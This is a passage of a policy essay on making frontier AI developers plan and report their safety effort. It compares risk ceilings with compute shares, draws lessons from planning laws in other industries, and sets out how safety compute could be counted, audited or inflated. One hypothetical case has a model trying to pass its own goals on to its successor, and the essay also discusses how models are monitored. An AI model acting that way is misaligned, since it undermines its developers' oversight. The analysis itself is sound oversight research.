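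A company has to make a required safety case before an accident happens. Ayobami proposes that regulators set the consequences in advance, so that a company without adequate protections could not release the model or, at the highest risk level, develop it further. This ties safety effort to the danger much more closely than a share of compute does. However, reviewers would have to assess a technical argument by people who know the model better than they do. A company could also pass every review while neglecting research that will only be useful in three years. An allocation plan could protect that research, so the two requirements complement each other.

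### A risk ceiling or fixed shares

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on assessed risk, if a government can run it well. Several outside organisations would get the same access as employees and estimate the existential risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, for example 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would still run a combined risk of about 42 percent.

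Timing is one reason for the preference. Reserving a constant share of compute for safety slows research throughout, and most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. If every stage takes 50% longer, a year-long early stage is extended by six months, but a two-week stage near the end, when AI systems do most of the research, is extended by only one week. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable in that late stage, because the risk is higher and more capable models could help with safety research.

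A risk ceiling would also encourage precautions that a required share of compute for safety doesn't capture, such as using a safer but less efficient design. If a company caught its model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the company should withdraw the model until it had a remedy. The ceiling would give the company a reason to do that, while a compute requirement would let it continue as long as it spent the required share on safety.

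The AI Futures Project still sees merit in shares because they are easier to check and harder to manipulate. With subjective risk assessments, companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and a hostile government could punish a company it disliked. A share applies equally to every company, and catching someone who takes a bribe to overlook misused compute is easier than proving that a risk estimate was biased. Assessors focused on near-term risk might also give companies little reason to do long-term safety research. The group recommends piloting a safety minimum early, before the institutions needed for a ceiling exist.

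Gan adds a condition in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A risk ceiling holds risk constant and lets the delay vary. If a government also promises that development won't fall too far behind schedule, it needs some assurance that safety research will produce enough knowledge before the deadline. Otherwise it may have to exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline.

### When cheaper compute helps

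Subsidies sound like the gentlest option, since they would give developers more compute for safety without taking any from customers. Jensen and colleagues tested a general subsidy, which developers can spend on safety or performance as they choose. The results depend on who gets it and how large it is:

- For identical developers, cheaper compute improves safety only if θ is below α/β, so that safety keeps up as all the compute grows.
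- A very large subsidy to one developer can bring the risk close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can afford to concentrate on safety.
- A modest subsidy to one developer can increase the risk, even if that developer is somewhat more careful than its rivals.

The result for very large subsidies assumes that a developer values performance only as a means of winning. A developer that also wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake might spend the extra compute on speed. The researchers checked their claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them in general.

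Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources can raise or lower the danger, depending on the number of firms. Neither model shows what would happen if the government reserved the compute for safety. Fist and colleagues propose something similar, in which federal contracts could subsidise compute for alignment teams. A company might respond by moving its own chips from safety to capability research, leaving its total safety compute unchanged. An allocation plan written before the subsidy would at least provide a baseline for detecting such a shift.

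### The opponents' reasons

The public debate in late 2026 is about AI rules in general, but opponents' objections apply more to some kinds of plan than others. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) warns against "heavy-handed AI regulation". He favours light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A compute floor would be hard to reconcile with this position, but a requirement to write a plan might be acceptable if the company could set the amounts itself.

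The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects mainly to different rules in different states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group's chief economist estimated that a federal law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. A single federal format for plans would meet the group's objection, which is fair if each state requires a different format.

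*Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that critics also cite competition with China. This concern matters more for rules that slow capability research than for a duty to disclose. The AI Futures Project thinks the US has some room even to slow down, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. It estimates that the US leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The group wants a slowdown, however, and anyone who doubts its estimates has good reason to be warier of a compute floor.

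Anthropic's chief executive has proposed federal AI rules, but Terry (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that they had met with a "chilly reception" outside his company. The president also opposes binding AI rules, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many at present, although four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development.

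Other critics would reject a planning law as too weak if it let each developer choose how much to allocate to safety, even if every developer kept to its plan. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The coalition also called for compulsory independent audits, since voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow.

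## What compulsory safety planning achieved in other industries

A law that makes companies write their own safety plans would be new for AI, but food processors, chemical plants, banks and electricity companies in the US already have to write such plans by law. Pension funds write down their investment policies on a similar principle. Some of these laws are more than thirty years old, so there is a record of what they changed.

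*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the approach its name. The government makes firms analyse their own risks and plan how to deal with them, but lets them choose the measures.

### When planning rules make sense

Suppose a factory leaks a toxic solvent into a river. A technology-based rule would make the owner install a particular filter. A performance-based rule would limit the leak to, say, 100 kilograms a year and let the owner decide how to stay below that. A management-based rule would make the owner trace where the solvent goes, look for ways to use less of it and write a plan.

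A rule requiring a particular filter works well if factories are alike and their equipment changes slowly, because one filter then suits them all. A limit on leaks works well if an inspector can measure them cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for planning rules is strongest where neither condition holds. Chemical accidents, for example, are so rare that a plant can run serious risks for years without having one, and the more than 15,000 facilities under the Environmental Protection Agency's accident rule differ too much for one technical fix to suit them all.

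Frontier AI clearly fails the measurement condition, since a developer can't currently show how far it has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. It is less obvious whether developers are too varied for a common rule, because there are only a few and they train their models in broadly similar ways. But Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as a kind of variety, and a law that prescribed this year's safety techniques in detail would become outdated. A compute floor avoids part of this problem by fixing an amount rather than a technique. It is still more like requiring the filter than requiring a plan, because it only makes sense if roughly the same amount suits every company.

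The main attraction of planning rules is that the people who know most about a risk decide what to do about it. They may also take rules they wrote themselves more seriously than rules from a regulator. The drawback is that a government usually requires plans because it can't judge the safety measures, and it will have trouble judging the plans for much the same reason.

### Whether the plan has to bind

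A planning law can require a firm to write a plan, to carry it out, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to work out which is needed. In the model, planning costs a firm Cp, and carrying out the plan brings it a payoff M. The firm learns M only by planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). If there is a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise it reveals nothing useful, E(M) is $100,000. Without any law, the firm will plan if Cp is less than E(M), and it will carry out the plan if M turns out to be positive.

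| Does planning look worth its cost? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | A plan |
| Yes | No | Carrying it out |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is probably the most common. OpenAI's compute pledge looks more like the third row, because announcing it cost far less than delivering the chips would have.

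The model also gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed. If planning costs $150,000 and E(M) is $100,000, the firm loses $50,000 by planning, so the expected penalty for not planning must exceed $50,000. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $500,000.

Making firms carry out their plans gives them a reason to plan less ambitiously. Suppose the first example also includes a 10 percent chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(M) falls from $100,000 to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan. If the law requires it to plan anyway, it has a good reason to leave out expensive measures. An AI developer with a binding allocation plan would have the same incentive, because the lower the figures it wrote down, the less it could be made to deliver. Binding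 figures may be necessary to convince competitors, but someone then has to check that they aren't artificially low.

### The proposal for AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They compare fixed rules to guardrails on a road, which only help if you know where the road goes. They compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which allows some movement but depends on a person holding the other end.

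Under Coglianese and Crum's proposal, a firm would document what each AI system is for and how it could fail or cause harm. It would test the system, fix the problems it found, and keep doing so for as long as the system was in use. Regulators could inspect the records, and outside auditors could examine the plan. Coglianese and Crum cite a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, which is plausible but can't be confirmed.

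Much of their argument depends on how varied AI is, from cars to social media to hiring software, so it is less relevant to a law for a few frontier developers. They also argue that a firm with a history of problems should face more frequent monitoring or need the regulator's approval for its plan, which applies better to such a law. For example, a company that had missed the figures in its allocation plan could lose the right to revise them on its own.

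Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for dangers that are well understood, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks for help with self-harm. Their approach is therefore compatible with a compute floor alongside a plan. They warn that firms will "go through the motions" without oversight, and they consider some form of auditing essential.

### Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts and elsewhere

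The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is the purest example of a planning law, because firms have to plan but don't have to carry out the plan. A firm that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse how these chemicals move through its plant and evaluate ways to use less. A planner authorised by the state has to certify the plan, and can refuse if it is poor. The firm sends the state a report on its planning, but the plan is confidential, so neighbours can't use it to put pressure on the firm.

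The law is therefore based on the assumption that many firms are in the second row of the table, where they would save money by using fewer chemicals but have never looked into it. That seems to have been true of quite a few. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. But these results were self-reported, and one small project would have been enough to count.

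Firms in the state used 41 percent less of the toxic chemicals in 1999 than in 1990, and their toxic emissions fell by 87 percent, which was better than the national average. The state gave the law at least part of the credit. But many other New England states without a comparable law also beat the national average.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides a much better test. Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so Bennear could compare plants with and without such rules, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under the rules. Those plants were also more likely to cut pollution at the source, for example by changing a process so that it needed less solvent.

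Estimates usually put the additional fall at about 30 percent, and it seems to have faded after roughly six years. This may be because firms find the cheap improvements when they write their first plan and have fewer left to find later. AI developers might not follow this pattern, because their technology changes so much between plans that they could find new cheap improvements every year. But it would be unwise to assume that a planning law will keep working just because it worked at first.

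The recorded falls, which are based on the firms' own data, may also be larger than the real ones. A plant only has to report a chemical if it uses more than a certain amount of it. If its use drops from just above that amount to just below, its releases disappear from the records, as though they had fallen to zero. According to a companion study summarised in Stavins and Miller (2004), *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, this effect may account for up to 40 percent of the observed decline in releases in Massachusetts. If the same share applied to the 87 percent fall in emissions, the real fall could have been as low as 52 percent.

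A planning law for AI that covered only models above a training-compute threshold would create the same kind of gap. A company that trained its next model just under the threshold would drop out of the safety statistics without changing anything that matters. Better checking can also make the figures look worse. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can raise or lower the pollution that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Likewise, the first proper audit of a developer's safety compute might produce a lower figure than the company had previously claimed, even if its real effort had grown.

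The evidence from toxic chemicals supports Coglianese and Nash's conclusion in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that planning strategies can improve firms' behavior, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

### More plans than inspectors could read

The US government required meat and poultry plants to write safety plans even though it didn't have enough people to review them. Inspectors used to rely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told plants to analyse every stage of production, identify the points where they could control a hazard and set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. They also had to record what they did when they missed a limit. Plants didn't need advance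 approval for their plans, but the department could penalise them later.

The department had inspectors at every plant, but they generally lacked the expertise to tell whether a plan was any good. Coglianese and Lazer report that in-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations at 44, including incomplete hazard analyses at 42. Staff in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates fish, visited each processor once a year. About half the time, the production line it chose to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

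Food still seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat fell by between 10 and 60 percent, depending on the product, and illness from seven major types of bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer point out that these are simple before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. But they suggest that a planning law can do some good even when the plans are badly reviewed, perhaps because many firms learn from doing the analysis even if no one reads it.

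### Banks' living wills

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires each of the largest US banks to write a resolution plan, or living will, that explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without causing other institutions to fail. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the full plan, only part of which is public.

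If both agencies find that a plan is not credible, the bank has to correct it by a deadline. If it doesn't, they can stop it from expanding or require it to hold more capital. If the problem remains two years after that, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

In April 2016 the agencies announced that, of eight of the largest banks, they had jointly found the plans of five not credible: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. They disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and because the law requires a joint finding, neither faced the threat of sanctions. Citigroup's plan had weaknesses, but neither agency rejected it.

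Four of the five banks corrected their plans by the October deadline. Wells Fargo did not, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after it had revised the plan again. The process changed the plans within a year of the first findings. The regulators could enforce their findings because they had the power to restrict a bank's business, whereas a fine of a few million dollars would have meant little to a bank of Wells Fargo's size.

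It is much harder to tell whether the plans would work, since none of the eight banks has gone bankrupt. The best evidence is indirect. Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, estimated that living wills raised the affected banks' yearly cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, and took this as a sign that investors had become less confident of a government rescue. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is less encouraging. The bank was not one of the eight, but it had filed a plan under a separate FDIC rule, and the government still felt it had to protect all its depositors.

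### California's wildfire plans

California's electricity companies write the plans that most resemble a safety allocation plan, because they connect spending to estimated reductions in risk. After power lines started a series of destructive fires, the state passed laws in 2018 and 2019 requiring every utility to submit a wildfire mitigation plan. Each plan lists measures such as trimming trees, insulating or burying lines and cutting the power in high winds, with targets and costs. The large utilities also estimate how much risk each measure removes per dollar.

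A specialised agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, has reviewed the plans since 2021. The state's Public Utilities Commission can fine a utility that doesn't substantially comply with its plan. An approved plan is also one of the conditions for a safety certificate, which makes it easier for a utility to recover the costs of a fire that its equipment causes.

From 2019 to 2023, the commission let the three biggest utilities collect about $27 billion from customers for wildfire prevention and insurance. Even so, the California State Auditor reported in 2022 that the new agency had approved plans with serious deficiencies.

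The best-documented failure concerns Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest of the utilities. In 2020 it planned extra tree clearance along about 1,800 miles of power lines, and it met that target. But the commission found that less than 5 percent of the work was on the 20 lines that PG&E itself had ranked as the most dangerous. In April 2021 the commission placed the company under closer supervision.

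An auditor who counted only miles would have concluded that PG&E had fully met its target. An AI developer could fail in the same way if it assigned every researcher it had promised but put most of them on problems it considered minor. To catch this, a reviewer needs the company's ranking of risks as well as its staffing totals.

The effect of the plans as a whole is hard to separate from the effect of the weather, but one measure seems to have worked very well. In July 2021, PG&E began adjusting equipment on its lines to cut the power within a tenth of a second when something such as a branch touches them. The company reported that ignitions on those lines in high-risk areas were about two-thirds lower in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020, though customers had more power cuts. PG&E introduced this measure in the middle of a planning period, so if the law had held it strictly to the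 measures in its original plan, customers might have waited longer for one of the cheapest improvements.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared with the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, had supported approval of the safety case.

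Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed that leaking or overflowing fuel could reach a very hot pipe. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for more than thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the ministry. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

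Independent review can fail to prevent empty plans. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent reviewer, whose signature gave people unwarranted confidence. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of pressure on the ministry to cut costs, which had distracted it from safety. He recommended that safety cases be short and easy to understand, and that the organisations that run the equipment write more of them in-house. An allocation plan should probably follow the same advice. It would also help to put unfinished work at the front, where a busy director will see it.

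### What carries over to AI

Having few firms makes review easier. The Department of Agriculture had thousands of meat plants to oversee, while a regulator of frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen companies and could read every plan closely, as the bank regulators do. The meat inspectors lacked expertise as well as time, so an AI regulator would still need people who understand the work.

The small number of firms also makes it much harder to tell whether the law is working. Bennear could detect an effect because her data covered 31,000 plants, many of them in states without planning rules. With a dozen developers under one national law, there would be no comparison group, and a single company's results could dominate any average. A regulator would have to rely on more direct evidence, such as records showing that a plan changed a budget decision.

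The pace of AI is a bigger obstacle. The banks whose plans failed in 2016 had submitted them in July 2015, nine months before the regulators responded. A frontier developer can train and release a new model in that time, so reviews would have to be faster, or a new training run would have to trigger one. PG&E's experience is also a reason to let companies add better measures between reviews, but not to let them cut the amounts in their plans.

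Utilities can base their wildfire plans on records of thousands of ignitions, so they can estimate with some confidence which lines are most dangerous and how much a dollar of tree trimming reduces the risk. AI developers don't yet have comparable statistics on catastrophes, and any figure for risk reduction per chip-hour would be mostly guesswork. A reviewer could still ask a developer to rank its own risks and then check whether the staff and compute went to the highest-ranked ones.

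## Counting safety effort and checking the count

A developer must count its staff and compute before a reviewer can check whether they went to its worst risks, and even honest counts can differ widely. Suppose a developer used 100 units of compute last year, 60 for research and training and 40 for its products.

| Use | Units | Booked under |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and training | 47.4 | Research |
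| Safety training of released models | 8 | Research |
| Safety research | 3.6 | Research |
| Evaluations | 1 | Research |
| Serving customers | 38 | Products |
| Monitoring | 2 | Products |

Evaluations here are tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety training teaches the models that the company sells to refuse harmful requests. Without changing an entry, the developer could publish any of these figures:

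| What it counts as safety | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Research compute | 6% |
| Safety research | All compute | 3.6% |
| Safety research, evaluations, monitoring | All compute | 6.6% |
| All of these and safety training | All compute | 14.6% |
| Safety research, evaluations, safety training | Research compute | 21% |

### Choosing the base

The first two rows describe the same work. Anthropic's estimate of about 6 percent, from one week in July 2026, is, like the first row, a share of the computing power used for AI research. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported this correctly. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". A reader would take that to mean that Anthropic used at least 6 percent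 of all its chips to watch its models. Both the share and the description of the work are wrong, and the share is too high by about half.

Research compute and total compute are both imperfect bases for measuring a developer's safety share. If the base is research compute, a developer can raise the share by booking research as something else. Total compute is harder to manipulate because an auditor can compare it with chip suppliers' bills, but safety's share of it also changes with the size of the customer business. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, training, research and internal use took at least 52 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66 percent a year later. On those figures, a company that gave safety 6 percent of its research compute in both periods would have reported a rise in safety's share of all compute from 3.1 to 4 percent.

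Any share also hides how much compute the safety team has. In Gan's scenario, a developer's total compute doubles every six months, so a team with a constant 5 percent has twice as many chips after half a year. When a developer pauses a large training run, the safety share of research compute can go up even though the safety team has no more chips than before. The simplest solution is to publish both shares and the amounts behind them.

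Ordinary financial accounts don't include these numbers. Anthropic's prospectus treats compute as one shared pool and separates only the cost of serving paying customers from the rest. Safety experiments, failed training runs and employees' everyday use of Claude presumably all fall into the rest, so the company has to count separately to find out how much went to safety.

### Sorting the work

Someone then has to decide what each job was for. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define capability work rather than safety work, because they want to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simple and very hard to cheat, but a company would then get no credit for moving chips to safety. They settle for a definition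 that excludes some work, and they would rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work go uncounted.

A safety share needs the same rule for doubtful cases, because a company that publishes one has an interest in making it large. Westover and Sheffield also ask that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to sort a job, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. That favours sorting by what the job does. A job that tests whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent counts as a safety evaluation, even if the capability team later finds the results useful. A test of how well the model writes code does not count, even if it runs on the same software.

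Safety training is the hardest of the four lines to place and, at 8 units, the largest. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives training a model to refuse criminal requests as an example of work that only reduces risks to society, along with removing child abuse material from training data and testing for national security risks. By that standard, at least part of the 8 units is safety effort. But the company would do much of this training anyway, because no bank would buy a model that helps its customers commit fraud. Both points are right, which is a good reason to give safety training its own line and leave it out of any headline figure for safety research.

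Monitoring should have its own line too, because the compute it uses can grow very quickly. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute of the work it covers, but the company has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the total goes to monitoring.

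At OpenAI's rate, the hypothetical developer's 2 units of monitoring would cover 10 units of work. Extending monitoring to all 38 units of customer service would take 7.6 units and raise the developer's broadest safety share from 14.6 to 20.2 percent without any new experiments. It also matters where a developer books monitoring. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI's figure reflects internal research, so OpenAI might book its monitoring inside the research base, while the developer in the example books it under products.

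### Work that serves both aims

Suppose 10 of the developer's 47.4 units of capability research went into getting models to check their own work. A model that catches its own mistakes is safer, and customers will also pay more for it. If the developer counts none of this work as safety research, the safety share of research compute stays at 6 percent. Counting half of it gives 14.3 percent, and counting all of it gives 22.7 percent. How the developer classifies one mixed project can change the safety share more than the choice of base does.

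Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. That description is fair for ties, but the rule doesn't settle how to count a project that someone judges to be 60 percent safety. If all of that project's compute counts as safety work, the total depends on many close judgments by people who work for the company.

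Casper and colleagues propose a stricter rule. A developer could exempt only work that doesn't make models more capable as a side effect, and would have to justify each exemption in writing for an auditor. Applied to a safety share, this rule would exclude much genuine safety research, since most research probably serves both safety and capability to some degree. It works better as a lower bound. The developer could report 6 percent for safety alone and another 17 percent for mixed work, and readers could decide how much of the mixed work to count.

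### Staff and money

A compute ledger misses work that uses few chips. Westover and Sheffield treat such work as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to slow down large training runs. It makes less sense for counting safety effort. According to Business Today, Anthropic has cautioned that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

Suppose the hypothetical developer employs 500 researchers and engineers, 60 of them with "safety" in their job title. That is 12 percent, twice the safety share of research compute. If 20 of the 60 spend half their time getting products ready for release, the developer has the equivalent of 50 full-time safety staff, or 10 percent. Job titles are easy to count but also easy to change, so an auditor would do better to ask a sample of staff what they worked on last month. Engineers who keep the shared chips running support every team. The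 company can divide their time in proportion to compute or leave them out, as long as it uses the same method every year.

Headcount will probably become less informative as AI agents do more of the research. An agent's labour is counted as compute, so a developer that also listed its agents as staff would count that labour twice. At Anthropic, safety's share was about 12 percent for research carried out by AI and 6 percent for research as a whole. If the overall figure includes the research carried out by AI, safety's share of the remaining research must have been below 6 percent.

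Spending figures include some safety work that counts of chips and staff miss, such as fees for outside chemists who try to get dangerous advice out of a model. Casper and colleagues note that human-written data is expensive but needs no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot of it. They therefore recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, so that a company can't avoid one threshold by substituting one resource for the other. Reporting both in a plan guards against the same substitution.

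Measuring safety effort by spending can mislead because compute prices vary. Anthropic says compute that it buys at short notice usually costs more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware. A safety team that got its chips this way would look better funded than a team that had the same number of chips on a long contract. Nor can Anthropic's spending on safety compute be reliably put at $356 million, which is 6 percent of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The July week may not have been typical, safety may have used cheaper or more expensive chips than average, and some of the money paid for employees' own use of Claude.

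### Keeping a log

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), which is true of the amount used. Gan cites research finding that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. These checks don't show whether a training run was for safety, so the company has to record each job's purpose when it starts.

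*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database that accounts for all of a company's compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. Each entry gives the type of work, user, kind of chip, model and data. In one invented entry, a researcher uses 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips for research and development. The company would then weight the different chips, divide the work into capability and other uses, and publish the totals.

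The weighting matters because chips differ so much. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If a company gives its safety team 10 percent of its chip-hours, all on old chips that are a third as fast as the rest, the team gets only about 3.6 percent of the company's processing capacity. OpenAI's researchers complained of something like this when most of their compute was on the oldest cluster, and a log without weights would not have shown the problem.

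An auditor can test whether a log is complete without understanding any of the research. A thousand chips provide 168,000 chip-hours a week, so the entries, including idle time, should add up to 168,000. If they add up to only 150,000, the company has to explain the missing 18,000. The test depends on the auditor knowing how many chips the company has, which the suppliers' bills can help establish.

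A complete log can still contain false entries. Dean and Larsen identify possible attacks on the data, both as it enters the database and between the database and the published figures. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, when companies would be under great pressure to cheat, but argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to detect the slowdown in their example, where capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent.

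Safety research compute is a much smaller quantity to measure. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, the hypothetical developer's 3.6 units could be anything from zero to nearly 10. If it is 6 percent of the figure the company reports, the true amount is between about 3.4 and 3.8. An audit of safety compute should state whether its error is a percentage of all compute or of the reported figure.

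### Sampling weeks and jobs

Anthropic's estimate covers a single week. That is a reasonable start, especially since Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method. But one week may not be typical, because safety work probably comes in bursts, as a company tests most heavily just before it releases a model.

Suppose the developer's safety research runs at a yearly rate of about 3 units for 44 weeks and 7 units in the eight weeks before launches, for an average of 3.6. A one-week measurement would show 5 percent of research compute in an ordinary week and nearly 12 percent before a launch, so a company that picked the week afterwards could choose the more flattering figure. Picking weeks at random would prevent this, but four random weeks would still miss all the busy ones about half the time. Logging every week is better, and software can do it easily. Sampling can then be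 reserved for checking whether the labels are right, which takes more work.

To check the labels, an auditor might draw 100 jobs from the safety research entries, giving larger jobs a proportionally larger chance of selection, and read the code and results of each. Suppose 20 turn out to be capability research. The best estimate is then that a fifth of the 3.6 units is mislabelled, with a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. That puts the true amount of safety research between 2.6 and 3.2 units, or 4.3 to 5.3 percent of research compute. If a few jobs account for most of the compute, the auditor should read all of those and sample the rest.

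The auditor also has to look outside the safety entries, because hidden research makes the base too small. The AI Futures Project describes one way to hide it: an outside company poses as an ordinary customer, uses the developer's model to generate training data and sends the data back, so the work is recorded as serving a customer. Some customers' work is also harder to inspect because the developer has agreed not to keep their data. Dean and Larsen treat classifying that compute as a separate problem.

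### Ways to inflate the share

Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for a different problem. If a law applies only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute, a company gains by making its development look small. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. The figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

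The same tricks raise a safety share, because they shrink the research total that safety effort is divided by. The table applies them to the hypothetical developer, whose true share is 6 percent of 60 units.

| What the developer does | Share it reports | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out 15 units of failed and discarded training runs | 8% | Counting everything that a project used |
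| Has a supplier do 10 units of its research | 7.2% | Counting bought-in work, with estimates where necessary |
| Books 10 units of research as customer service | 7.2% | An itemised report that an auditor can check |
| Releases a half-built model publicly after 20 units, then treats it as free material | 9% | Counting the developer's own recent public releases |
| Labels 3 units of capability research as safety | 11% | A written justification for every safety entry |

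The first trick, which may not look like one, is to leave some compute out of the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends excluding discarded branches and repeated computations from a model's training compute. Casper and colleagues object that this would let companies omit much of their real development work. If a safety share were calculated the same way, a developer that wasted a lot of compute would also appear to devote a larger share to safety than it does.

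Relabelling is harder to prevent than the rest. An auditor can find a missing training run by adding up chip-hours, but recognising a false justification takes expertise, and a good researcher could write a plausible safety rationale for almost anything. Requiring a written rationale still has some value, because a particular person has to write it and a colleague who knows better can later point to it.

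Casper and colleagues also want authorities to revise the rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year. But if the definition of a safety share changes, the share can rise while the work stays the same. When a developer changes its definition, it should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one period.

### Counting publications instead

Outsiders who can't see a company's log can still count its publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

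The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who says his result accurately measures something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. A commenter soon found part of the explanation, which is that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site that Finke's program had not searched.

A more thorough search would fix that, but other problems would remain. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can change a year's safety share by 17 percentage points. A short note counts as much as a year's work by twenty people. DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its main models, which lowers its safety share regardless of what its safety team does.

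The most serious problem, which another commenter raised, is that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If the hypothetical developer released 15 safety papers and 15 capability papers in a year, safety would account for 50 percent of its publications but only 6 percent of its research compute. If it then held back ten of the capability papers, safety's share of publications would rise to 75 percent. A regulator that rewarded companies for a high share would therefore reward secrecy. Publications are useful for judging the quality of safety research but nearly worthless for measuring its share of a developer's research.

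### Auditors who classify the work

The AI Futures Project considers two ways to make sure that compute booked as safety research is used for it. One is to have outside auditors classify the compute. They would verify that the company used it for safety and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights from that work into its best models.

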